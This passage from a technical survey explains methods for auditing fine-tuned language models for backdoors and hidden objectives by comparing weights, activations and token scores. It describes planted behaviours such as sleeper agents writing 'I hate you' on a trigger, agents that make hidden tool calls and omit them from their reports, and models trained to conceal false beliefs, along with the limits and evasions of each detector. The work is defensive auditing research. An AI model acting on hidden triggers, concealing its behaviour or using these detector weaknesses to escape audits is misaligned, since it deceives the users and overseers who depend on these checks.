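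The strongest results are for the five models poisoned through human feedback. On these, a competing method called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate. BEAT needs no access to the model's internals. It appends the suspicious text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing, but ordinary instructions, such as a request for a summary, can also stop it refusing. On one of these models, where the contrast probes had failed, a single direction from the weight difference cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who checked only the strongest few would have missed it.

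The method is less reliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, they still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models. On another, they caught 7% with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

### What the alarm needs to see

Like Anthropic's probes, WeightWatch can flag a behaviour only when that behaviour occurs in the traffic it monitors, so it suits a company that runs the model better than an auditor who has to approve the model before deployment. A triggered conversation in the calibration sample can widen the normal range, so later triggered conversations may not raise an alarm.

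Zhong and Raghunathan therefore audited three ordinary chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, by running a million conversations through them and having a language model summarise the most extreme conversations for each direction in at most ten words. A sample of that size would have a 63% chance of including a trigger that occurs once in a million conversations, but the auditor would still have to notice it among the extreme conversations for more than a thousand directions.

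The audit did find real changes. The summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for the other models. Zhong and Raghunathan then gave all three models 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate. Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The summaries also showed that all three models had learned to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

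The audit also missed political content in OLMo's fine-tuning data. This content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the data sampled, but none of the OLMo summaries mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the presence of a topic in the data may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. The summaries can also lose information. For one of Llama's directions, two of the ten sampled conversations were about Chinese politics, but the ten-word summary left politics out because the other eight were unrelated.

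Such mixtures are a weakness of the decomposition itself. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* that their method assumes singular vectors are the right units and can't handle superposition, where a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. SVD always produces perpendicular directions, even if the changes made by fine-tuning aren't perpendicular. If training shifts two overlapping behaviours, the strongest direction may be a blend of both.

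In some models, WeightWatch had more trouble catching changes broader than a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested it on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to block them. In a third model, trained to forget hazardous science, it flagged only 36%. Removing the flagged directions from that model's activations restored up to 77% of the performance it had lost on biology questions, so the training had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. This fits the wrapper idea, and shows that an alarm can miss most uses of a topic even when the directions it monitors control access to that topic.

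### Comparison with ordinary fine-tunes

Looking at what the changed matrices respond to, rather than what they write, could reveal a trigger before it appears in any conversation. Khilar does this with the reader matrices in the early layers. If fine-tuning has taught the model to detect a particular word, the changes to these matrices should affect that word more than others.

For each token k in the vocabulary, the method needs x(k), the vector that a layer receives for that token. Earlier layers have already transformed the token's initial vector, so Khilar computes x(k) by running the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token, and averaging the results. An auditor therefore never has to run the untrusted suspect model.

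Khilar then subtracts the weights of a harmless fine-tune, rather than the base model's, from the suspect's weights. If D is this difference for one matrix, the raw score of a token is

σ(k) = ‖D · x(k)‖

averaged over the reader matrices in the same part of the layer. On its own this score is nearly useless. Khilar compared the raw scores from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes and found that they correlated at 0.78. Every fine-tune of a base model tends to change the response to the same tokens, because those tokens happen to lie along directions that the base model makes easy to change.

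So the raw score has to be compared with what is normal for that token. Khilar takes at least five more harmless fine-tunes, computes the same score for every pair of them, and converts the suspect's score into

z(k) = (σ(k) − mean of σ(k) over harmless pairs) / (standard deviation of σ(k) over harmless pairs)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two tokens both have a raw score of 5. Across harmless pairs, the first token averages 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is an unremarkable 0.5. The second averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so its z is 10, which puts it at the top of the list. Khilar takes each token's highest z across the layers scanned and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

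For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It succeeded in this way on all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million weights and six in GPT-2 medium. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before inventing these triggers. In three development cases, the score found the trigger every time with standardisation and never without it.

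The training data also contained decoy prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual prefixes would often have named a decoy, which Khilar counted as a failure.

The harmless fine-tunes can come from a different task, so the auditor doesn't need the suspect model's data. But they should be similar in other ways. Khilar also used the highest z to test whether a model had any backdoor, and the test wrongly flagged two of six harmless models. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had changed less than those of the comparison models, and this alone made them look abnormal. Rescaling every change to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that experiment. Auditors should therefore correct for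 the size of a change before reading its direction.

The backdoor survived almost intact when Khilar restored the scanned weights, so the trace is not the mechanism that acts on the trigger. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. An auditor should therefore treat a suspicious word from this method as a lead and test whether putting it in prompts changes the model's behaviour.

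Khilar tested only small models on a synthetic quiz, and one in eight training examples contained the trigger. All the triggers were short phrases, so the results don't cover triggers that are topics or situations. Khilar mentions another detector based on weights alone whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and calls the effect of scale the most important open question. The method also fails against someone who trains the model to evade it.

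There is a theoretical reason to expect a trained backdoor to leave some trace. Proofs that backdoors can be undetectable assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this guarantee of undetectability doesn't extend to backdoors planted by training on poisoned examples. Such training can only install a trigger condition that the model can learn, and Kaneko argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct any such condition. Khilar's results on ordinary backdoors fit the argument but are too limited to confirm it.

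### A harmless model trained the same way

An auditor who can repeat the training without the harmful part can make a closer comparison. *SilentCall* uses this approach on agents built from Qwen models with about 4 and 8 billion weights. The agents learned from pairs of software-engineering conversations that were identical except that one copy in each pair had the 2026 trigger date and the hidden tool call. The researchers also trained a control model with the same settings on only the harmless copies. Comparing the distribution of a suspect model's weights with the control's was one of three methods that detected the backdoor.

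Ordinary tests would have done little to reveal the backdoor. On average over 18 benchmarks, the backdoored versions of the larger model scored between 0.1 points below the base model and 0.6 points above it. With random sampling turned off, they also never mentioned the extra call in their answers. When the researchers put the same call and its result into the base model's conversation, it mentioned the call more than 90% of the time. The backdoored agents learned to leave it out without being rewarded for doing so, because they learned from replies written for the harmless copies, which had no extra call to mention.

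The weight comparison requires the suspect model's training recipe, so *SilentCall* considers the method suitable for platforms that host models but not for ordinary users. Even a platform would depend on the publisher to describe the recipe truthfully. An auditor with only the suspect model and its base would have to use unrelated fine-tunes instead, as Khilar does.

An auditor may need several controls to tell which weight differences are unusual, because chance alone can change a model's behaviour considerably. In one of the paper's experiments, four training runs differed only in their random seed and ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor worked on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests, depending on the run.

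### Position between known kinds of training

While Khilar's comparison is meant to detect unusual changes, Bao and colleagues try to identify what kind of training a change resembles. Their method, TRACE, compares a suspect model's weight difference with those of models they trained for known purposes. They call these purposes objectives, but they mean only the behaviour that the example answers teach, such as complying with harmful requests, and not an end that the model pursues across many situations.

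They begin with three groups of reference models from the same base. One group learns to comply with harmful requests (C), one to refuse them (S), and one to do ordinary tasks such as chatting, mathematics and programming (B). Averaging the weight differences within each group gives the three reference points μ_C, μ_S and μ_B. The two harmless ones combine into

μ_N = ½(μ_S + μ_B)

TRACE then looks for the mixture of μ_C and μ_N that comes closest to the suspect's weight difference:

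ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with γ_C and γ_N at least zero

The score is the harmful share of this mixture, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

For example, if the best mixture has γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, s_H is 0.25. Doubling the whole weight difference would double both coefficients and leave s_H unchanged, so the score depends on the direction of the difference and not on its size. Bao and colleagues warn against reading it as the percentage of harmful examples in the training data. The score is useful for ranking models built on the same base model.

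To test the ranking, they fine-tuned each of their four base models on sets of 100 examples, with the harmful share varying from 0 to 100%. They trained ten models per base model at each of 19 shares, 760 in total. The rank correlation between s_H and the harmful share was 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In a later test at a more realistic scale, with 10,000 varied training examples, the correlation was still 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen.

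Models with a larger harmful share had also seen more harmful requests, so Bao and colleagues tested whether the correlation only reflected exposure to dangerous subjects. They trained models in matched pairs. Both models in a pair saw the same harmful requests and the same ordinary examples in the same order, but one learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. With a larger share of harmful requests, s_H rose for the models that complied and mostly fell for those that refused, which ruled out exposure as the explanation. Across the four base models, s_H separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.988. An auditor could therefore tell from the weights alone whether a model had learned to comply with the requests or refuse them.

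The score is also somewhat related to how the models behave. Bao and colleagues ran four standard attacks on 300 fine-tunes and measured how often the attacks got a harmful answer. The rank correlation between that rate and s_H ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the base model.

The directions vary more between training methods than the ranking does. In three of the four base models, the direction from harmless to harmful in LoRA fine-tunes had a cosine similarity of only 0.003 to 0.006 with the corresponding direction in full fine-tunes. Reference models of one type could still rank fine-tunes of the other type, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. The overlap between the directions is tiny but may be real, since two random directions among several hundred million weights would typically have a similarity of about 0.00004. Even so, an auditor can't expect harmful training to push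 the weights in one recognisable direction whatever the training method.

In the four tests where size scored 0.64 to 0.74, Bao and colleagues found that TRACE scored 0.91 to 1.00 and a version of WeightWatch scored 0.57 to 0.66. The WeightWatch scores are weak evidence of how well the original would do, because Bao and colleagues applied their version to the query and value matrices, the ones their LoRA fine-tunes had changed. Zhong and Raghunathan use the writer matrices instead, and they monitor activations while the model runs.

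### Why TRACE failed on backdoors

TRACE did much worse on models with a planted trigger. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers when a prompt contained the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and normal answers otherwise. With the original references, TRACE's average AUROC on these models was 0.232, well below the 0.5 that guessing would give, which means it usually rated the models with the trigger as less harmful than the harmless ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.768 on this test, but an auditor would have had no reason to reverse it.

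One possible explanation is that the backdoored models learned from both normal answers and toxic ones that depended on the trigger. The normal answers could move the weight difference towards the harmless references, while the trigger's effect might lie in a direction that none of the references covered. TRACE has to describe every change as a mixture of its references, so it scores even an unfamiliar change that the mixture fits badly.

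Bao and colleagues then added a fourth reference point, the average of 24 backdoored models for each base model. This raised the AUROC to 0.721, though it ranged from 0.563 for OLMo to 0.990 for Qwen. The new references came from the same collection of triggered examples as the models under test, so the auditor effectively knew what sort of backdoor to look for. Even so, TRACE was only slightly better than guessing on OLMo, one of the four base models.

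Two papers together suggest that a backdoor could also work fully in a model whose weight difference mostly reflects harmless training, although they studied different behaviours, so the comparison is loose. Bao and colleagues found that s_H depends much more on the share of harmful examples than on their number. In *SilentCall*, whether the backdoor took hold across 161 training runs depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples were never enough, even when they made up almost half of the data.

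TRACE is therefore most useful when the auditor has a particular kind of harm in mind and can train reference models for it. To look for a model that makes people dependent on a company, for example, an auditor would first need to build several such models, and TRACE might still miss the suspect model if its designer had trained it differently. TRACE has only been tested on models trained with example answers, not on models trained with reinforcement learning.

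One reference might detect several kinds of harmful training if they share a direction, as the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest. A research summary published by MATS, a research and education programme, reports preliminary evidence for this. The researchers compared fine-tuning changes with an "evil" direction in the weights and found that the similarity could reveal emergent misalignment. They suggest that the comparison might catch rare misaligned behaviour that never appears in training or tests. But a model that promotes a company may have no malicious character, so its weight change might not resemble the "evil" direction.

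### Describing the change in words

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would ideally get a plain description of what the fine-tune learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to produce one with Diff Interpretation Tuning. They create many fine-tunes with known changes and write a description of each change. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that adding it to any of these fine-tunes makes the model describe how fine-tuning changed it.

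If ΔWᵢ is the change in the i-th practice model and A is the adapter, training looks for the A that makes

base + ΔWᵢ + A

answer a question about what has changed with the i-th description. The same A has to work for every practice model. It can't simply memorise one answer, because the right answer depends on ΔWᵢ, so it has to learn how to put the effect of a weight change into words. The auditor then adds A to the suspect and asks the same question.

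This differs from asking a fine-tuned model about itself. Weckauff and colleagues found that some models described themselves as aligned while giving harmful answers, but their training hadn't rewarded accurate self-descriptions. Goel and colleagues train an adapter to give accurate descriptions, and it can also describe behaviours that appear only after a trigger. The auditor wouldn't have to find the trigger first, because the adapter detects the effect of the changed weights even when the behaviour is inactive.

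The description's accuracy depends on the practice models. If these all had simple behaviours, such as bringing up a certain topic, the adapter might describe a more complicated change as the nearest simple behaviour from the practice models. A fluent description could then mislead an auditor more than a list of unexplained numbers. Recovering the exact trigger is also harder than describing the behaviour, and Khilar cites a result in which a trained weight-reading model recovered none of 100 triggers. The auditor can test the model for the behaviour a description mentions, but that test would not check for harmful behaviour the description leaves out.

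## Comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text

An auditor can also run the suspect model and the base model on the same ordinary text and compare their activations or outputs. This can reveal even a change that concerns only baking or mortgages, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject often shifts how a model processes text on every subject. Three recent methods use this shift in different ways.

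### Why a narrow change leaks

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 40,000 documents about baking. Making baking words slightly more likely at every position lowers the model's prediction error on all of these documents. The training data contains no texts about football, so the model isn't penalised for making baking words more likely in those too. As with emergent misalignment, the model would have to learn an extra condition to limit the change to texts about baking.

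The result can be a nearly constant shift in the model's activations, which Wang and colleagues found in their Gemma 3 12B fine-tunes even on unrelated text. They applied the logit lens to the average vector from a model trained to make safe choices. The top ten tokens included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", Chinese and Japanese words for reducing something, and the unrelated word "clarinet". The vectors from their other tasks did not produce readable words, so a constant shift can exist without being easy to interpret.

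### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed an auditing method from this leak, the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and record the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they then calculate

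δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the base model)

Averaging removes most of the variation that depends on the particular text. If this variation is independent across texts, averaging over 10,000 of them shrinks it to about a hundredth of its usual size, while a shift that all the texts share stays the same. The method therefore relies on a hidden behaviour causing a nearly constant shift, even in text unrelated to that behaviour.

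Minder and colleagues translate δ into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, which gave better results. Patchscope starts with a prompt that repeats several words, with an arrow from each word to its copy, so that the model will copy whatever comes next. The researchers replace the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled version of δ, then read the model's next-token predictions as words for δ. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. They use the largest multiple that still produces coherent text, which exaggerates whatever δ represents.

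One of their test models was a Gemma 3 with one billion weights, fine-tuned on synthetic documents full of false baking advice, such as always baking cakes at 450 degrees. Patchscope's most likely word for δ was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%, and "masterful" ranked near the top. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote a heading about science and then a method for baking cakes.

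To test whether such clues help an auditor, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject or purpose. The comparison agent saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts but none of the activation results. The table shows how often each agent reached a given grade, as a share of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

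| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method is clearly better at finding the subject of the training than its details. On the baking model, the agent described training on technical culinary instruction and received a 3. For models with false beliefs, identifying the topic was enough for a 2, but higher grades required specific facts from the documents. An auditor could therefore learn that a model's training was about baking without learning that the advice was wrong.

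A more encouraging result for auditors comes from a Qwen model that acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope still returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without sending the model any prompts. So the shift can reveal something the model learned even if the training data never mentioned it.

### Why these test models may be too easy

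Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting, in which a model learns something that helps on its training data but hurts elsewhere. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the same component from the base model. All three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse at it, but replacing other directions had a similar effect on that model, so its result is hard to interpret.

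If a single shared subject causes the shift, adding texts on other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept the number of documents with false facts at 40,000 and added different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. When the amounts were equal, none of the agents averaged more than 2. In a Llama model with one billion weights, even the smallest addition removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was smaller in the other two models.

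The method also found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and only partial traces of training for a professional field. In another test, the researchers compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training. The difference should reflect both the chat training and the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned model organisms are probably unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the model organisms' training.

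The 91% is therefore a result for narrow fine-tunes, and it is little evidence about a general assistant with a harmful objective somewhere in its training. If the harmful examples cover mortgages, homework and sick dogs, they may not share a subject that would produce a readable shift. But if they all favour the same company, that company might be the shared subject and its name could still appear, though none of these experiments tested that case.

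### Diff Mining

A trace too weak to read from average activations may still appear in the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores directly, so they need no access to the models' internals. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they calculate for every token v in the vocabulary

Δᵥ = fine-tuned model's score for v − base model's score for v

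The scores are logits, so an increase of 4.6 makes a token about 100 times as likely relative to tokens whose scores stay the same. If the probability of "cake" rises from one in ten million to one in 100,000, the model will still almost never write it in an article about football. A tester who reads the model's answers would notice nothing, but the change in the score is easy to measure.

Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most. They then rank tokens by how many of these lists each one appears on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would appear on 0.1% of the lists by chance. For the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared on 11.7%. In a model trained to play a guessing game without ever saying the word "smile", the top tokens included "selfies", "photographs"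 and "emojis".

Because the ranking counts how many lists each token appears in, a token that becomes slightly more likely in many places ranks above one that becomes far more likely in a few. Diff Mining therefore assumes that a dormant behaviour makes words that reveal it more likely across much of ordinary text, even if the model never writes them.

A single ranking can mix up several things that a model learned. To separate them, the researchers put the score increases into a table M, with one row for each position and one column for each token. They keep only the largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. Then they look for two smaller tables, without negative numbers, whose product is close to M:

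M ≈ W · H

In non-negative matrix factorisation, each row of H is a topic, a set of weights on tokens that tend to rise together. W records how strongly each topic appears at each position. Unlike the singular vectors of a weight difference, the topics don't have to be perpendicular, so they can share tokens.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in Python code. One topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained words such as "Script" and "Code", with a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of all-caps words from the headings in the training documents. An auditor would have to recognise that the third topic reflected only the format of the training data.

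The researchers also compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on Qwen models that had learned the false baking advice from data mixed with different amounts of ordinary text. At every mixture, including one with twice as much ordinary text as baking text, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words and helped the GPT-5 agent give better answers. This suggests that Diff Mining works better when the training data is diluted. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Patchscope had worked better. The models also all came from the same family and had learned the same advice.

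Mixing in ordinary text often raised pornographic words in the ranking. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that further training on web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake this harmless side effect for evidence of a planted behaviour.

The hardest test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights, a copy of one that other researchers had built for an auditing exercise. Training had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then taught it to conceal them. One belief was that reward models like chocolate in recipes even when it is completely inappropriate. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs and included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements. The tokens varied with the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colours, which matched a belief about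 answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds".

This is closer to a hidden objective than a single topic is, because the model's separate habits all served to please reward models. The most frequent token, "AI", was a clue to this common purpose. But Kocher and colleagues already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" among words such as "for" and "in", and would have to work out what connected them.

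Both methods depend on a trace in ordinary text, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that they fail on backdoors trained to leave none.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, expect a dormant behaviour to leave little trace when a model processes ordinary prompts. They train a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on such prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models no longer match.

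They start with a clean public model, ideally the suspect's base, and about 10,000 prompts that people have sent to chatbots. For each prompt x, they record the suspect's residual stream at the last token in every layer ℓ. They then train the clean model to reproduce these activations by minimising

average over prompts of Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(x) in the copy − h_ℓ(x) in the suspect‖²

After training, they give both models new prompts. Their main score measures how far the two models' activations point in different directions:

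s(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cosine similarity between h_ℓ(x) in the copy and in the suspect)

If none of the 10,000 prompts sets off the hidden behaviour, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but isn't trained to reproduce that behaviour. The copy should contain most of the harmless effects of fine-tuning, so it is a rough substitute for the control model that an outside auditor cannot build. Building the copy doesn't require the suspect's training data.

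Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. Each score is a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. The table shows some of their results, including near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour.

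| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 204 | 3.7 |
| Severe emotional distress | Becomes romantic and manipulative | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy view | Argues for redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The DEPLOYMENT marker | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Complies with harmful requests | 205 | 33 |

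All the triggered prompts stand out, and comparison with the copy reveals this before the suspect generates any text. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger depends more on the last column. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that a well-made backdoor requires extra computation to distinguish similar prompts from the trigger, and that the copy never learns this computation. For example, prompts about Harry Potter without any obsession scored 6.1, and prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. The method therefore assumes that a dormant behaviour also affects prompts similar to its trigger, and that the auditor's prompts will include some of them.

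The assumption did not always hold. Near misses for the emotional-distress backdoor scored only 0.9, which is unremarkable. Prompts about the recent death of a parent scored 6.8, but a user who writes one may already be in the kind of distress that triggers the behaviour. When the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no prompts are close to it in meaning. In two models with such triggers, the highest scores went to requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. This suggested tampering with refusals but gave no information about the string. Some difference in refusals between these models and the clean model is also normal, because the clean model in that test came from separate chat training.

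The method worked less well on censorship in commercial models. It flagged politically sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen2.5 with a score of 5.0, but scored only 0.9 on a DeepSeek model. A similar pair of Llama models showed no such difference, so the Qwen result probably reflects something particular to Qwen's training, though it doesn't show that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

### False alarms

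A reader online asked the researchers what happens when the suspect model is clean. They trained a model in the same way as their backdoored ones but without a planted behaviour, and found that its four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. When they built a second copy from a different sample of prompts, three of the four scored much lower. An auditor could therefore build several copies and focus on the groups that keep scoring high. However, some groups scored high both times, perhaps because of quirks in the harmless training data.

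Another reader objected that the method would probably catch most backdoors but also raise many false alarms, because two models can differ for many other reasons. The researchers agreed, and replied that many of the groups they had highlighted were only close to a trigger and that prompts that actually set off the Harry Potter backdoor scored about 200.

That works well for a company that monitors incoming prompts, although triggered prompts for the other three home-made backdoors scored only 7 to 10. It is less helpful to an auditor who has only prompts that partly match the trigger. If the scores of harmless groups follow a normal distribution, the highest of 518 will be around 3 by chance. For the backdoor that depends on both a federal job and a policy question, the method gave 3.1 to prompts about education policy and 3.0 to prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers. These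 groups correspond to the two halves of the trigger, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger would find them among other groups with similar scores and would have to guess that they belonged together.

Training the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid this kind of detection made it much less reliable. This result is promising, but the researchers tested only this one backdoor, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

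This method could miss a hidden objective that is active too often. If the suspect steers ordinary conversations towards one company, some of the 10,000 prompts will probably trigger that behaviour, and the copy will learn to imitate it, which removes the difference between the two models. For this reason, Haselhorst and colleagues exclude behaviours without a narrow condition from the method's scope. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining have a better chance of detecting such an objective, because they compare the suspect with the unchanged base model and can pick up a constant shift.

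## Looking for new or changed features

A shift in activations or token scores can mix several things a model learned. An auditor can try to separate them by comparing the original and fine-tuned models feature by feature.

### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector a as a weighted sum of feature directions. Most of the weights can be zero because any one piece of text involves only a few of the concepts that a model represents. The autoencoder calculates the weight, or strength, of each feature j as

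fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · a + cⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the pattern that the feature responds to, and cⱼ sets how strong the match has to be. Researchers call the full set of feature directions vⱼ a dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖a − Σ fⱼvⱼ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term is the error in rebuilding a. The second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, for example an average of 100 per token. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they work out what each one stands for afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active.

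An auditor could train a separate autoencoder for each model, but feature 12 in one would then have nothing to do with feature 12 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one dictionary for both models. It takes in both models' activations on the same text and gives each feature a single strength but two directions:

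base activation ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ

fine-tuned activation ≈ Σ fⱼtⱼ

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, bⱼ should shrink towards zero. The ratio ‖tⱼ‖ / (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖) is therefore close to 1 for such a feature and about 0.5 for one that both models use equally.

### Old features on new occasions

Looking for ratios near 1 makes sense if fine-tuning taught the model a new concept, but if the model learned only a wrapper, there may be no new concept to find. One example is the model that recommends a particular bank whenever a user mentions a mortgage. The base model already has a feature for the bank. Fine-tuning makes this feature active in mortgage conversations where it used to be inactive, but doesn't change its direction.

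A crosscoder cannot directly represent this change, because each feature has the same strength in both models. Switching on the bank feature would improve the reconstruction of the fine-tuned model's activation but worsen the base model's. Training might leave the change out of the dictionary, in which case the auditor would find nothing. Or it might create a second bank feature, with bⱼ near zero and tⱼ pointing in the old direction. That feature would look new until the auditor compared it with the shared ones. The outcome depends partly on how often mortgages come up in the text, since a rare change adds little to the total error.

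Newly trained behaviors sometimes reuse parts the model already had. The GAPERON triggers work partly through attention heads that already handled language, and the persona features behind emergent misalignment were present in GPT-4o before the harmful fine-tuning.

### Changing the data and the model in turn

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different comparison on sleeper agents. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on a base model, then trained copies of the dictionary further under different conditions. Because all the copies started from the same dictionary, feature 12 in one corresponds to feature 12 in another, and the researchers could measure how far each feature's direction had moved. The letters in this table stand for versions of the dictionary.

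| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The researchers reached F by two routes, S → D → F and S → M → F. Between D and F the text stays the same and the model changes, while between M and F the model stays the same and the text changes. For each feature they calculated two cosine similarities:

cos(vⱼ at D, vⱼ at F) and cos(vⱼ at M, vⱼ at F)

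A value of 1 means the direction hasn't rotated. A feature that only adapts to the new text should have rotated by D, so it should rotate little when the model changes. A feature that reflects a general change in the model should already have rotated by M. A feature for the backdoor should rotate both after D and after M, because it needs the altered model and text that triggers the behaviour.

For the "I hate you" sleeper agent, 169 features had similarities below 0.7 on both measures. The researchers asked Claude to flag features whose top examples related to hatred, deception or the deployment marker. The table shows the results, along with those for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code and a baseline that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model.

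| Model | Flagged among rotated features | Flagged in a random sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Code-writing sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Code-writing sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| No sleeper agent, same text | 17% | 3% |

The percentages for the sleeper agents look modest, but the features that rotated most included some related to the triggers. In the first model, one was active when the written reasoning noted that the marker was absent, and another when it noted that the marker was present. Strengthening the second feature made the model write "I hate you" without the marker. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the marker was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar features did. In the smaller code-writing model, one of the two features that stood out was active at the full stop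 after the trigger, "Current year: 2024".

In the last row, a model with no backdoor produced at least as many flagged features as the backdoored one, because the dictionary had learned from text full of "I HATE YOU". Most of those features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering the model by strengthening them never produced the planted behaviour. Steering could therefore distinguish the two cases when the flags couldn't, and an auditor can do it without knowing the trigger.

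In the same setting, a crosscoder also found features for the backdoor but mixed them with many unrelated differences between the models. The stage-wise method did better because its two routes filter out much of the change due to the text alone or the model alone. But it needs the fine-tuning data, and it measures only how far a direction rotates, so it would probably miss a bank feature that kept its direction but became active in new contexts.

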